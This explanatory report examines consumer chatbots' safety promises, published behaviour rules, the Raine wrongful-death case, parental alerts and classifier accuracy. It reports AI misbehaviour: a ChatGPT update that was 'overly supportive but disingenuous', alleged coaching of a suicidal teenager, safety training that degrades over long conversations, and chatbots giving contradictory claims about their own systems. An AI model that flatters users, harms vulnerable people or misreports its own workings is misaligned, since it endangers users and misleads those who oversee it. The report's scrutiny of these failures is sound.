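# Transparency, Auditability and User-Safety Commitments for Consumer Chatbots

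## Consumer chatbots and the promises companies make about them

A consumer chatbot is a conversational AI that a company offers directly to the public. Some are general assistants, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, which people use for anything from homework to tax questions. Others are companion apps, such as Character.AI and Replika, which their makers sell as a source of friendship, romance or emotional support. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report from the Virginia legislature's technology commission, concluded that separating the two has no meaningful policy benefit, because people also use general assistants for companionship and the risks come from the same technology and design features.

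Chatbot companies publish rules for how their products should behave, announce protections for users at risk and release some results of their own tests. Many of these are voluntary commitments, public promises that no law required, like those that leading AI companies made to the White House in 2023. Whether such a promise protects anyone depends on what happens after the announcement, most of which the public cannot see.

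### The parts of a chatbot

A consumer chatbot is built on a large language model, which has processed huge amounts of text and produces a reply by predicting which words are likely to come next. The company then trains the model further to refuse some requests and handle others with care. Its replies are still probabilistic, so the same question can get different answers. JCOTS pointed out that even the developers do not know in advance how a chatbot will answer a given message. A company that promises its chatbot will respond in a certain way is therefore, in effect, making a promise about how often it will do so.

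Users of a consumer chatbot interact with a model and the systems the company builds around it. Before each conversation, the company inserts hidden instructions in ordinary text, called a system prompt, that set the chatbot's tone and limits. Automated systems called classifiers run alongside the model and sort messages, conversations or accounts into categories such as "possible suicide risk" or "probably under 18". Other software then acts on the category, for instance by changing a setting or notifying a parent. The account also has its own settings (a date of birth, a linked parent, a content filter), and the app adds buttons, reminders and pop-ups.

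ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI launched on 18 August 2026, shows how much of a chatbot product can lie outside the model. According to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (last updated October 2026), OpenAI assembled the teen version from "settings, prompts, classifiers, and interface features" rather than building a separate app or model. These features take effect when the company knows or suspects that an account holder is between 13 and 17. Where the stated age may be wrong, a machine-learning system estimates the user's age from signals such as the age of the account, hours of activity and conversation topics. Two 15-year-olds can therefore get different products if one gave a true date of birth and the other registered as an adult and the classifier failed to identify them as a minor.

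A company can change any of these parts without the user noticing. It can put a new model behind an old name, rewrite the hidden instructions overnight or move the threshold at which a classifier reacts. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it a week later. The company said the update had made the model "overly supportive but disingenuous" (quoted in the legal magazine Lawdragon, 2026). Changes also reach different people at different times. OpenAI switched on the teen features gradually, so the institute's testers had to confirm that their accounts had them before re-running any tests. A test result describes one configuration on one date, and it can become outdated without anyone outside the company knowing.

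### How many people use them

By its own counts, OpenAI had more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users in February 2026 (*An update on our mental health-related work*, 2026) and over 1 billion by September. Pew Research Center surveys cited by JCOTS found that about half of US adults used chatbots in 2026, and a quarter of all adults used them almost daily. Among US teenagers, 64% used chatbots in 2025, with 28% using them almost daily. In the Youth AI Safety Institute's 2026 survey, 67% of children aged 9 to 17 had used an AI chatbot, and 40% mentioned ChatGPT, far more than mentioned any other. OpenAI designed its teen version for users no younger than 13, four years older than the youngest children in that survey.

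Figures for emotional use are much less settled. Pew found that 14% of American adults use chatbots for companionship or emotional support. The UK's AI Security Institute found that around a third of its respondents had used one for emotional support in the past year. ABC News' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens, promising a more age-appropriate chatbot* (2026) cites a 2025 study by the advocacy group Common Sense Media, which found that more than 70% of American teenagers turn to chatbots for companionship and half use AI companions regularly. These surveys covered different populations and asked different questions, so the gaps between their figures mean little. Even the lowest figure amounts to more than 35 million American adults.

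### Four kinds of promise

A single safety announcement often runs together promises of quite different sorts, and each sort takes different evidence to check.

Some promises are about a company's process, such as testing models before release or consulting clinicians. In its February 2026 post, OpenAI described "new evaluation methods that simulate extended mental health-related conversations" as part of its continuing work on how its models detect and respond to distress. A company could keep a promise to test and still release a model that had failed. Users cannot see whether a company ran such tests or what it did when the results were bad, which only internal records would show.

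Promises about behaviour concern what the chatbot will or will not say. OpenAI's Model Spec is a behaviour specification, a published document stating how a company wants its model to respond, and its section on users under 18 tells the model not to suggest "that it has personal feelings for a U18 user". On launch day, an Associated Press story carried by ABC News reported that, according to OpenAI, the chatbot "is prevented from" suggesting such feelings. This is a stronger claim, because telling a model what it should not do states an aim, which allows for an occasional lapse, while "is prevented from" describes the product as it stands and can be refuted by one counterexample. Anyone with an account can look for counterexamples, but finding out how common they are takes much more work.

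In a feature promise, a company commits to something its product will do. Since September 2025, OpenAI has told parents who link their account to a teenager's that they will receive "safety notifications in limited high-risk situations", and in August 2026 it said it was adding notifications about eating disorders. Both parent and teenager have to opt in. A parent can quickly confirm that the feature exists, but it is much harder to find out whether it works when needed. Testers at the Youth AI Safety Institute explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new parent-linked accounts without triggering an alert. Accounts with weeks of such conversations did trigger alerts.

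In a disclosure promise, a company says it will publish something. OpenAI wrote of its new evaluation methods, "We'll share more about this work in the coming weeks". Readers can easily check whether OpenAI published a later post, but almost any post on the subject would fulfil the promise because OpenAI didn't commit to sharing any particular figure or method.

### From promise to protection

Take the parental alert and ask what would have to be true for it to help a teenager in danger.

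The promise first needs a precise rule. "Limited high-risk situations" leaves open whether one explicit statement of suicidal intent is enough to trigger an alert or whether signs must build up over weeks. Most parents would probably assume that one statement is enough. A rule that an outsider could test would name the event, the response and the time allowed. For example, a company could commit to messaging the linked parent within an hour of a teenager stating an intention to die. Without such a rule, the company and its critics can disagree about whether a missing alert was a failure.

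The rule then needs a safeguard to carry it out. A safeguard is any part of the product meant to prevent or reduce harm to users. For an alert, a classifier has to recognise the message, other software has to turn that finding into a notification, and the notification has to reach a parent who has linked the account. Even if each part works on its own, the alert can fail because two of them are not connected.

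Two measures help show how often the sequence works. Prevalence is the share of users or messages in which something occurs during a given period, and OpenAI has published estimates of it for signs of suicidal crisis. The compliance rate is the share of tested replies that meet a stated standard. Neither directly shows parents how many of the conversations that should have produced an alert did produce one. That number would not be enough by itself either, because a more sensitive classifier flags more teenagers in danger but also produces more false alarms about teenagers who are fine.

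At this scale, small failure rates affect many people. If, purely for illustration, one user in 10,000 is in crisis in a given week, that is 100,000 people among a billion users. A safeguard that works for 99% of them would fail 1,000 people every week.

Independent checks guard against a company's interest in reporting favourable results. The fullest form is an audit, in which someone independent of the company examines the product against stated criteria and reports a conclusion. The Youth AI Safety Institute worked from outside, sending more than 4,000 prompts to ChatGPT before and after the teen launch. It gets part of its funding from industry, including makers of products it assesses, though it says it keeps full editorial control. Other checks start inside the company. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire,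 METR and Transluce, that would evaluate its models' alignment (roughly, whether they behave as intended), safeguards and monitoring systems. The protocols include a secure on-site environment and disclosure of conflicts of interest.

Finally, the company has to face consequences for breaking a commitment, such as damages, a fine, lost customers or an order to change the product. A voluntary commitment often carries no penalty of its own. JCOTS judged that social media companies' voluntary commitments had been "largely ineffective at addressing harms". A promise that turns out to be false can still get a company into legal trouble, because consumer-protection law generally forbids companies from misleading their customers.

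### Transparency, auditability and protection

Transparency, auditability and protection are different things, though people often use the words interchangeably. A company is transparent when it publishes information about its chatbot. A chatbot is auditable to the extent that outsiders can get the evidence needed to check a claim about its behaviour. Protection means that users come to less harm.

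OpenAI became more transparent about what it wants ChatGPT to do when it published its rules for under-18s, but the document doesn't show how often ChatGPT follows them. To estimate that rate, outsiders need accounts in a known configuration and enough test conversations. To learn what happens to real teenagers, they need records that only the company holds. Even when outsiders can test a rule, the results may be bad. They can test the rule against claiming feelings, for example, and the Youth AI Safety Institute reported that ChatGPT "still talks like a friend when teens treat it like a person." A company could also run an excellent crisis safeguard without publishing anything about it, and outsiders would be unable to count the people it protected.

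Companies often offer transparency without allowing audits, which isn't surprising. Publishing a rule takes little effort, and the company chooses what to publish, while opening a product to auditors means giving up control over what they find. JCOTS calls the current situation "information asymmetry", in which companies closely guard their data, test reports and product access while governments and researchers gather their own evidence slowly and often indirectly. Some of this secrecy has a good reason, since the most informative records are private conversations, many of them with people in crisis. One set of such records came before a judge only because of a lawsuit.

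### The Raine case and the scrutiny that followed

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old student in California, died by suicide in April 2025. On 26 August his family sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco Superior Court. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) lists claims of wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. The family's lawyers, Edelson PC (2026), also list a claim of deceptive business practices under California's Unfair Competition Law.

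The family alleges that ChatGPT coached Adam towards suicide. According to Fortune (2025), they also allege that OpenAI's systems detected how serious his conversations had become but did not end them, because the company put continued engagement ahead of his safety. If that is right, the classifier worked but did not lead to an adequate response.

OpenAI denies responsibility. In a November 2025 filing, the company called the death a tragedy but said that ChatGPT had not caused it (Claims Journal, 2025). Its lawyers wrote that Adam had told the chatbot of recurring suicidal thoughts from years before he used it, and that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, called the filing "disturbing" and accused OpenAI of trying to find fault with everyone else, including Adam. The two accounts conflict on causation, but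 they disagree less than they seem to about what the chatbot wrote, because a chatbot can recommend help a hundred times and still give dangerous replies in between. A company that measured only referrals would count those conversations as successes.

OpenAI gave the court the chat transcripts under seal. The family later chose to keep only some of them sealed, according to a December update to OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025).

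The case is still pending. In February 2026 a judge granted a petition to coordinate 12 wrongful-death suits against OpenAI, including Raine's, and paused them until a trial judge took over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). By July about two dozen suits alleged that ChatGPT had led people to harm themselves, and Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, reported that plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more, in litigation that could last years. On 1 December Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reported that the coordinated group included 33 suits, before Judge Ethan Schulman. Much depends on whether ChatGPT counts as a product or a service. OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would exempt it from product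 liability law and its stricter standards. The families argue that the company's design choices are product defects.

Companies made many of their promises about chatbots after the Raine suit. On the day the family filed, OpenAI published a post about safeguards it hoped to improve. It introduced parental controls in September 2025 and the teen version eleven months later. State legislators also considered almost 100 chatbot bills in more than 30 states during 2026, according to JCOTS, and 16 states had passed chatbot legislation by the end of July.

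Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI over its safety promises on October 14, 2026, following a suit by Florida in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states' main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims, particularly in what it told parents, about products that were in fact harmful. The measures that the states call a façade include OpenAI's unfulfilled pledge to give more of its computing power to safety research and the 12+ and 13+ age ratings it claimed for its app.

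## Published rules for chatbot behaviour

The states suing OpenAI object mainly to what the company told parents. OpenAI's Model Spec explains much more fully how ChatGPT should treat teenagers, but few parents are likely to have read it. OpenAI published the first version in 2024 and the latest on 29 October 2026. Anthropic has a comparable document for Claude, which it calls a constitution, and Microsoft published its own rulebook in September 2026, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026). Google, Meta, xAI and Character.AI rely more on policies addressed to users. Their promises are harder to check because rules for users don't specify how the chatbot should respond.

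### What the companies publish

OpenAI added much of the Spec's guidance on vulnerable users in the year after the Raine suit. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that in October 2025 the company extended the section on self-harm to cover signs of delusion and mania, instructing the chatbot to acknowledge a person's feelings without reinforcing ungrounded beliefs. The same revision introduced a section called "Respect real-world ties", which discourages language or behaviour that could contribute to isolation or to emotional reliance on the chatbot, even if the user sees it as a companion.

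OpenAI added the under-18 section in December. *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) presents it as guidance for users aged 13 to 17, grounded in developmental science. With a teenager, the model should refuse to take part in self-harm, sexualised or violent immersive roleplay, dangerous activities, substance misuse or attempts to conceal harm. If there is a credible risk, it should suggest safer alternatives and encourage the teenager to involve a parent, another trusted adult or a professional. OpenAI clarified the rules on how the chatbot should relate to teenagers in August 2026, on the day it launched ChatGPT for Teens.

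The October 2026 revision of OpenAI's Model Spec reorganised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected and following relevant social and professional norms. OpenAI also retired most of its guidance on style. The newsletter writer Mowshowitz compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and judged them similar in philosophy and practice. He regretted the loss of passages on kindness and loving humanity, which he didn't consider matters of style.

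OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the Spec describes the model and not the entire product. A parental alert could therefore fail without the model breaking any rule in the Spec. OpenAI also writes the rules as a target, usually zero to three months ahead of what its models do. It says models fall short because training lags behind the text, sometimes teaches the wrong behaviour and cannot cover every situation. That is a fair description of the technology, but it lets OpenAI answer almost any bad transcript by saying that the model has not caught up yet. OpenAI could reduce this problem by putting a date beside each rule.

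Some announcements include a rough date. On 30 October, a day after the new Spec, OpenAI said it would narrow ChatGPT's answers about weapons and security systems for users it classifies as teenagers. It expected to begin the changes within weeks, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Tightens ChatGPT Weapons Rules for Teens and Adds Violence Safeguards* (2026).

Anthropic published Claude's current constitution in January 2026. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) calls it a crucial part of training and explains that it sets out the company's reasons as well as its intentions. *Claude's Constitution* names Claude as its primary audience, whereas OpenAI says it writes its Model Spec mainly for people. The constitution covers Anthropic's general-access models but not all of its specialised ones. Anthropic concedes that Claude may not always live up to the constitution and promises to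 be open about the gaps, for example in system cards, which report a model's tests and known risks. A separate usage policy, in the version that took effect in September 2025, forbids the people and businesses that use Claude to promote suicide or self-harm with it, among other things.

Among the other companies, Google comes closest to publishing a behaviour specification. Its policy guidelines for the Gemini app are far shorter than OpenAI's or Anthropic's documents, and list outputs that Gemini should not produce, including instructions for suicide or self-harm. xAI began publishing the system prompts for its chatbot Grok in May 2025, so outsiders could read some of the instructions Grok receives. Meta has terms of service for its AI products. Character.AI's community guidelines mostly cover the characters and conversations that its users create.

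### Who can overrule whom

A chatbot can receive instructions from the company that made the model, from a developer who built an app on it and from the user. They will sometimes disagree. OpenAI (2025), in the October 2025 edition of the Spec, dealt with this by giving every instruction one of five levels of authority:

1. Root rules come only from the Spec, and nobody can override them in a conversation.
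2. System rules also come from OpenAI, which can vary them by product or by a user's characteristics, such as age.
3. Developer instructions come from whoever built the app.
4. User instructions come from the person chatting.
5. Guidelines are defaults that give way even to hints. Someone who asks for a realistic pirate has implicitly accepted some swearing.

To answer a message, the model should collect every instruction that might apply. It should then discard any that conflict with a higher-level instruction or that a later message at the same level has replaced, and follow the rest. Mowshowitz found this order fundamentally unchanged in the October 2026 edition.

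OpenAI illustrates the Spec's order of priority with two requests. The chatbot should refuse to help a user make a bomb, because a hard safety rule overrides the request. It should generally comply when a user asks to be roasted, because the Spec's policy against abuse ranks below the user's own wishes.

Companionship produces harder cases. Suppose a lonely adult asks ChatGPT to play a jealous partner who talks them out of seeing their friends. Users can normally choose what character the model plays. But OpenAI placed "Respect real-world ties" at root level, so neither the user nor a developer who built a companion app on the same model could switch that rule off. The model should refuse to encourage the isolation, even if it continues with a milder version of the role. If the user were 15, the under-18 rules, which OpenAI counts among its hard rules, would also apply.

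The ranking does not resolve conflicts between two root rules. Under the October 2025 edition, the model should default to inaction in those cases. That is sensible for software about to delete someone's files, but much less so for a conversation with a suicidal person, where not answering can also do harm.

A rule's level, which determines who can override it, matters as much as its wording. In October 2026 OpenAI moved its rule on controlling and communicating side effects, which concerns actions the model takes in the world, from root to user level. According to a Claude model that Mowshowitz consulted, the change made no functional difference because of what users could already do. Still, anyone checking whether a safety rule has survived a revision needs to check its level too.

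Anthropic's constitution, as published in January 2026, generally gives the most weight to Anthropic's guidance, then to that of businesses building on Claude, then to that of users. It also sets a few protections that those businesses cannot remove. For example, Claude should point users to emergency services or give basic safety information when someone's life is at risk.

### Six clauses, from easy to hard to check

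OpenAI has a good test for whether a rule has substance. A reader should be able to take a realistic prompt and write an answer that another reader can see clearly follows or breaks the rule. Some published clauses pass this test easily, while others fall far short.

| Clause, in paraphrase | Document | Evidence needed to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Do not suggest personal feelings for a user under 18 | Model Spec | A transcript |
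| Point users to emergency help or safety information when life is at risk | Claude's constitution | A transcript and a judgement about the danger |
| Refuse sexualised or violent immersive roleplay with teenagers | Model Spec | A longer transcript and a definition of "immersive" |
| Do not take a side merely because the user seems to want it | Model Spec | Matched conversations |
| Avoid language that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance | Model Spec | A definition and trained raters |
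| Optimise replies for the user's benefit, not for revenue or unhelpful time in the app | Model Spec | Company records |

If ChatGPT tells a test account registered to a 14-year-old that it loves her, the transcript is enough to show that it has broken the first clause. A ban on claiming to be conscious would be about as easy to check. Some replies, such as "I care about you", are borderline, but raters could settle most of them with a page of examples. Roleplay is harder to check because a scene can begin harmlessly and change over dozens of messages. The Youth AI Safety Institute reported that ChatGPT kept refusing explicit sexual roleplay in its tests.

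Testing whether a chatbot slants its answers to please users requires more than one transcript. A tester would need two sets of accounts whose earlier messages suggest opposite political views, and would then ask both the same neutral question many times. If the stance of the answers differed consistently between the two sets, by more than the normal variation between replies, that would be evidence of a breach.

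The clause on isolation and reliance is harder to test because it depends on what language "could" do. "I'm always here for you" might comfort one person and keep another from calling a friend. Raters would need a written definition and practice on shared examples, and whoever ran the test should report how often the raters agreed. Even with perfect agreement, the ratings would describe only the language, so researchers would have to follow people over time to find out whether they became more isolated.

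The last clause in the table is about what OpenAI trains its models to pursue. In March 2026, OpenAI updated one ChatGPT model to cut "teaser-style phrasing" such as "You'll never believe…". Users could see those phrases, but nobody outside the company can tell whether they came from training that rewarded longer sessions or from some accident without records of the training objectives and product experiments.

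A vague clause can often be made measurable, at a price. Here is one way to rewrite the rule on isolation and emotional reliance for teenagers:

> This commitment covers conversations in which a user registered as aged 13 to 17 says they prefer ChatGPT to friends or family. From 1 April 2027, fewer than 1 in 1,000 of these conversations will contain a reply that presents ChatGPT as a substitute for those people, urges the user to stay when they try to leave, or advises them to hide the conversation from a parent.

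This version specifies a population, a behaviour, a threshold and a date, so a tester can check it statistically. A tester who finds no failures in *n* independent conversations can be 95% confident that the true rate is below roughly 3/*n*. Confirming a rate under 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 conversations without a failure, and they would have to resemble what real teenagers write. One bad reply would not disprove the claim, but several in the first thousand conversations would cast serious doubt on it.

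However, the new clause covers only three behaviours. A company could train its chatbot to avoid all three and still let it foster reliance through constant flattery, which the original wording does cover.

### Terms of use

Users have to accept a chatbot's terms of use before they start chatting. In *Do Chatbot Developers Act Responsibly toward their Users?*, Aaronson and Moreno (2026) describe these terms as a contract that sets guidelines for users' behaviour and prohibits activities that may harm the platform, its users or third parties. They compared what OpenAI, Google, xAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek had put on their websites, including their terms, with each company's technical documents. They also asked an older and a newer chatbot from each company the same five questions about user rights and welfare.

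The four companies' websites and terms were not connected to their technical documents, so a reader could not trace a statement about user welfare to a change in how a company trained its model. None of the companies named a person responsible for its chatbot's conduct, which leaves an injured user with no specific person to hold to a promise.

The chatbots themselves gave the most detailed answers. Aaronson and Moreno found no policy on self-harm when they searched xAI's website in December 2025, yet Grok 4's answer was that it follows a specific protocol "every single time" when a risk is "genuine and imminent". That answer should not be treated as a commitment by xAI because, as the two researchers acknowledge, chatbots produce plausible text and are not designed to give verified information about their own systems. OpenAI's models gave contradictory answers about whether the company trains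 on users' conversations. GPT-4o's answer was that it does so only if users opt in, while GPT-5's was that it may do so unless they opt out.

Terms of use can also shift risk onto the user. In its November 2025 filing in the Raine case, OpenAI argued that Adam had violated its terms, which bar under-18s from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent and bar anyone from using it for suicide or self-harm. It also pointed to a clause in which users accept that they use the service at their sole risk. A suicidal teenager's message can therefore call for care under the Model Spec and also breach the terms. Companies need some rules against misuse, and barring minors from using a product without consent is not unreasonable. But OpenAI wrote its self-harm guidance for users in this position, so it could foresee their distress.

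### Meta's internal standards

In August 2025, Reuters reported on an internal Meta document called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". It ran to more than 200 pages and set out which replies staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the company's chatbots. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved it. One rule allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", though the document prohibited describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable.

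Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed the passages about romantic talk with children after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called the examples "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and said the company prohibits content that sexualises children. He admitted that enforcement had been inconsistent. Meta declined to give Reuters the revised document.

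Meta's explanation that this was an error is hard to accept as it stands, because the content passed through so many departments, which suggests it was policy. The standards gave sample prompts with acceptable and unacceptable replies, which raters need, and in that respect they were more testable than most of what chatbot companies publish. Parents could not compare them with Meta's public statements until someone leaked the standards.

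The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec says that the public text may omit details but is "fully consistent with our intended model behavior". It also allows OpenAI to issue system-level instructions through more detailed policies. The claim of consistency may well be true, but an outsider would have to read those policies as well to check it.

### Broad principles or precise rules

Anthropic makes the strongest case for principles over specific rules. It accepts that rules make a model's behaviour more predictable and easier to test, and it keeps a short list of absolute prohibitions for the gravest harms. In most other situations it prefers to explain its reasons and rely on Claude's judgement, because rules don't cover every case and can do harm when a model follows them rigidly. Anthropic gives the example of a model trained always to recommend professional help to people seeking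 emotional support, even when that doesn't serve them. Such a model might learn that it cares more about protecting itself from blame than about the person it is talking to.

The Raine case somewhat supports that worry. A rule that required only referrals would have been easy to verify, and on OpenAI's account of the conversations, ChatGPT could have complied with it.

OpenAI argues for more explicit written rules. If the only rule is "be helpful and safe", it says, people have no way to debate what the chatbot should refuse, and the model makes those decisions instead. In its view, greater intelligence doesn't solve this, because it can't settle which trade-offs between values are right. Explicit rules also let users tell a fault from an intended behaviour, and oblige the company to make any change openly. OpenAI accepts that such rules will never capture everything, and wrote in *An updated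 Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models must also "exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don’t explicitly address".

The two companies' approaches are closer than the names of their documents suggest, although Mowshowitz thinks the contrast between OpenAI's rules of action and Anthropic's emphasis on character has, if anything, widened. He also complains that many of the new Spec's examples have obvious answers and don't teach anyone how to handle difficult cases. This is a serious weakness for verification, because two raters will agree that a chatbot shouldn't help build a bomb whatever the rules say, but they need guidance on cases like a teenager who says she is joking about wanting to die.

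A small set of precise prohibitions, supplemented by broader principles, would probably protect users at risk best. A company knows some of the replies it never wants a child in crisis to receive, such as help with a suicide note or advice to hide a plan from their parents. It loses little useful judgement by banning those outright and publishing how often its chatbot breaks the ban. Prohibitions are also harder than requirements to satisfy with an empty gesture. But over the next hour of conversation with that child, a model that only followed a checklist would probably do worse than one that also took account of the checklist's purpose.

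## How safeguards for users at risk work

Suppose a 16-year-old who has linked her ChatGPT account to her mother's spends two hours telling the chatbot about a falling-out with her friends. Shortly before midnight she writes, "I don't think I'll be here next week." She could be talking about a family holiday or suicide, and OpenAI's systems have to distinguish between the two. The company has described, at least in outline, each stage of what should happen next.

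### One message through ChatGPT

The first safeguard is the model's own training. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), the company has trained its models since early 2023 to withhold self-harm instructions and shift to supportive language. With GPT-5 it added a method called safe completions, which teaches a model to help as far as it safely can, sometimes by answering only part of a request. A well-trained model would probably ask the girl what she means. Outsiders can judge that reply but cannot see the training examples behind it. Training makes a good reply more likely but does not guarantee one, so the model may still mistake her message for holiday news.

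Classifiers examine the conversation separately. A classifier typically scores each message by how closely it resembles known examples of suicide risk, and other software acts if the score passes a threshold. OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) describes classifiers that assess text, images and audio in real time. Some check the chatbot's replies, and OpenAI's software blocks any that appear to violate the model's safety training, with stronger protections for minors and people who haven't logged in. The company's accounts of the system give no thresholds or miss rates. In August 2025 it admitted that some content had gotten past the safeguards, usually because a classifier underestimated its severity. The girl's message contains no word for death or harm, so it could easily score too low.

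A worrying message can also change which model answers. In September 2025, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that when the system detected acute distress, it would send some conversations to a reasoning model, regardless of which model the user had picked. Reasoning models spend longer working through the context before they answer, and in OpenAI's tests they followed safety guidelines more consistently and were harder to manipulate. By October, OpenAI had revised the plan so that such messages would go to GPT-5 Instant, which could respond sooner, if the user was on the automatic setting or a non-reasoning model. OpenAI has changed ChatGPT's default model since then, so the current routing may be different.

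According to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system parental controls on ChatGPT*, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said this rerouting is temporary and applies to single messages. If the girl's next message is about homework, the usual model may answer it. Turley also said ChatGPT will name the active model if asked, but most users in distress are unlikely to ask. OpenAI has not said whether the router and the parental alerts depend on the same classifier. If they do, a single missed message could cause both to fail.

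The reply should also include a crisis line. ChatGPT refers people to 988 in the United States, Samaritans in the UK and the directory findahelpline.com elsewhere. In 2025 OpenAI described this logic as "built into model behavior", so a model that fails to recognize the danger won't make the referral. Testers can easily check whether the reply gives the right number for the country, but finding out whether anyone calls it is much harder because the call happens outside the app.

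The steps so far can happen without any person seeing the message. For teenagers whose accounts are linked to a parent's, OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) says that a small team of specially trained people reviews cases where the system detects potential self-harm. OpenAI's descriptions don't give the team's size, its qualifications or how many cases it dismisses. Reviewers can misjudge a dark joke or reach a real emergency too late.

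If the reviewers find a serious concern, the girl's mother may get an email, text message or push notification. According to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, the alert briefly states the type of concern and links to support where available, but doesn't include a transcript. The same page lists several limits. A teenager can link to only one parent or guardian, and either can end the link at any time, though the parent is notified if the teenager does. Alerts may not work for a few hours after the accounts are first linked. Alerts about disordered eating cover ordinary chats but not ChatGPT Work or Codex, OpenAI's tools for longer tasks and programming. OpenAI also warns that the alerts are not real-time monitoring and may miss some concerns, as Youth AI Safety Institute testers found.

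Adults have had a similar option since May 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that a user can nominate one adult, who has a week to accept. When the system detects a serious self-harm concern, ChatGPT first tells the user that it may notify this person and suggests ways for the user to start the conversation. Trained staff then decide whether to send the notice, and OpenAI aims to complete that review in under an hour. An hour is quick for a staffed service but may be too long for someone in immediate danger. Adults without a trusted contact still get the helpline and the model's reply, but no one is notified.

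OpenAI treats threats to other people differently from self-harm. Its reviewers can ban accounts, and the company notifies police of an imminent and credible risk to others, according to its *Our commitment to community safety*. In August 2025 OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to police, out of respect for users' privacy. A month later it said it was working out when to contact emergency services, for example if someone's life was in imminent danger and it could not reach a parent.

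### Why most flags can be wrong

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that about 0.15% of users active in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. Such rare conversations are hard to detect without also flagging many users who are not at risk.

If 0.15% of 1,000,000 users are in crisis, that is 1,500 people. Suppose, using invented accuracy figures, that a classifier catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the other 998,500 users. It would produce 1,350 true alerts and 9,985 false ones, and miss 150 people in crisis. About 12% of its 11,335 alerts would be correct.

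Most of the alerts from the classifier in this example are false, even though it rarely misjudges any one person. For each person in the crisis group there are 666 outside it, so wrongly flagging even 1% of those outside produces more false alerts than there are real cases.

The company can reduce the false alarms by raising the threshold, at the price of missing more people. The other rows in this table are also illustrative:

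| Threshold | Real cases caught | Real cases missed | False alerts | Alerts that are right |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Loose: catches 97%, wrongly flags 5% | 1,455 | 45 | 49,925 | 3% |
| As above: catches 90%, wrongly flags 1% | 1,350 | 150 | 9,985 | 12% |
| Strict: catches 70%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 1,050 | 450 | 999 | 51% |
| Very strict: catches 50%, wrongly flags 0.02% | 750 | 750 | 200 | 79% |

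Engineers call the last column "precision" and the share of real cases caught "recall." In a footnote to its estimates, OpenAI says it has to tolerate some false positives to get useful recall. A better classifier can improve both precision and recall, but moving the threshold on the same classifier only trades false positives for missed cases, or the reverse.

Human review can make alerts considerably more accurate. Suppose reviewers in the 90% example pass on nine out of ten real cases and dismiss 95% of the false ones. Parents and contacts would then receive 1,215 true alerts and about 500 false ones, so 71% of the alerts would be correct. But the reviewers would also have dismissed the cases of 135 people in crisis, in addition to the 150 the classifier missed.

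Across a billion users, the same classifier would flag more than 11 million accounts a week, and spending five minutes on each would require over 23,000 full-time reviewers. OpenAI needs to review far fewer accounts for its alerts, since most users have no linked parent or trusted contact. Even so, a small team with a one-hour target probably needs a fairly strict threshold, which would miss more cases than parents expect.

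The right threshold depends on the response it triggers. Showing a helpline number to someone who is fine does very little harm, so a company can do it at the first sign of trouble. Telling a parent that their child may be suicidal is far more serious, and it makes sense to require stronger evidence. A company should therefore publish recall and precision separately for each response. A single figure for "detection" could describe only a helpline banner that appears almost every time, and leave out the alert that a parent is relying on.

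### Long conversations

The girl in the example wrote her message after two hours of chat, which makes a bad reply more likely. In August 2025, on the day the Raine family sued the company, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards worked better in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. Its example was a chatbot that correctly offers a suicide hotline when a user first mentions intent but, many messages later, gives an answer that breaks the rules.

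OpenAI didn't explain the cause in detail, but the way language models work suggests a few possible causes. A model bases each reply on the conversation so far as well as on its training, so after hundreds of messages in an intimate or despairing tone, it is more likely to reply in the same tone. Training and testing on mostly short exchanges would leave a model poorly prepared for this. A model can also process only a limited amount of text at once, so in a very long conversation, that text may no longer include an early warning sign.

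Starting a new chat can cause the opposite problem, because the warning signs stay in the old one. If the girl opens a new conversation and asks for help with a letter to her parents, the request looks harmless unless you've read what she wrote the night before.

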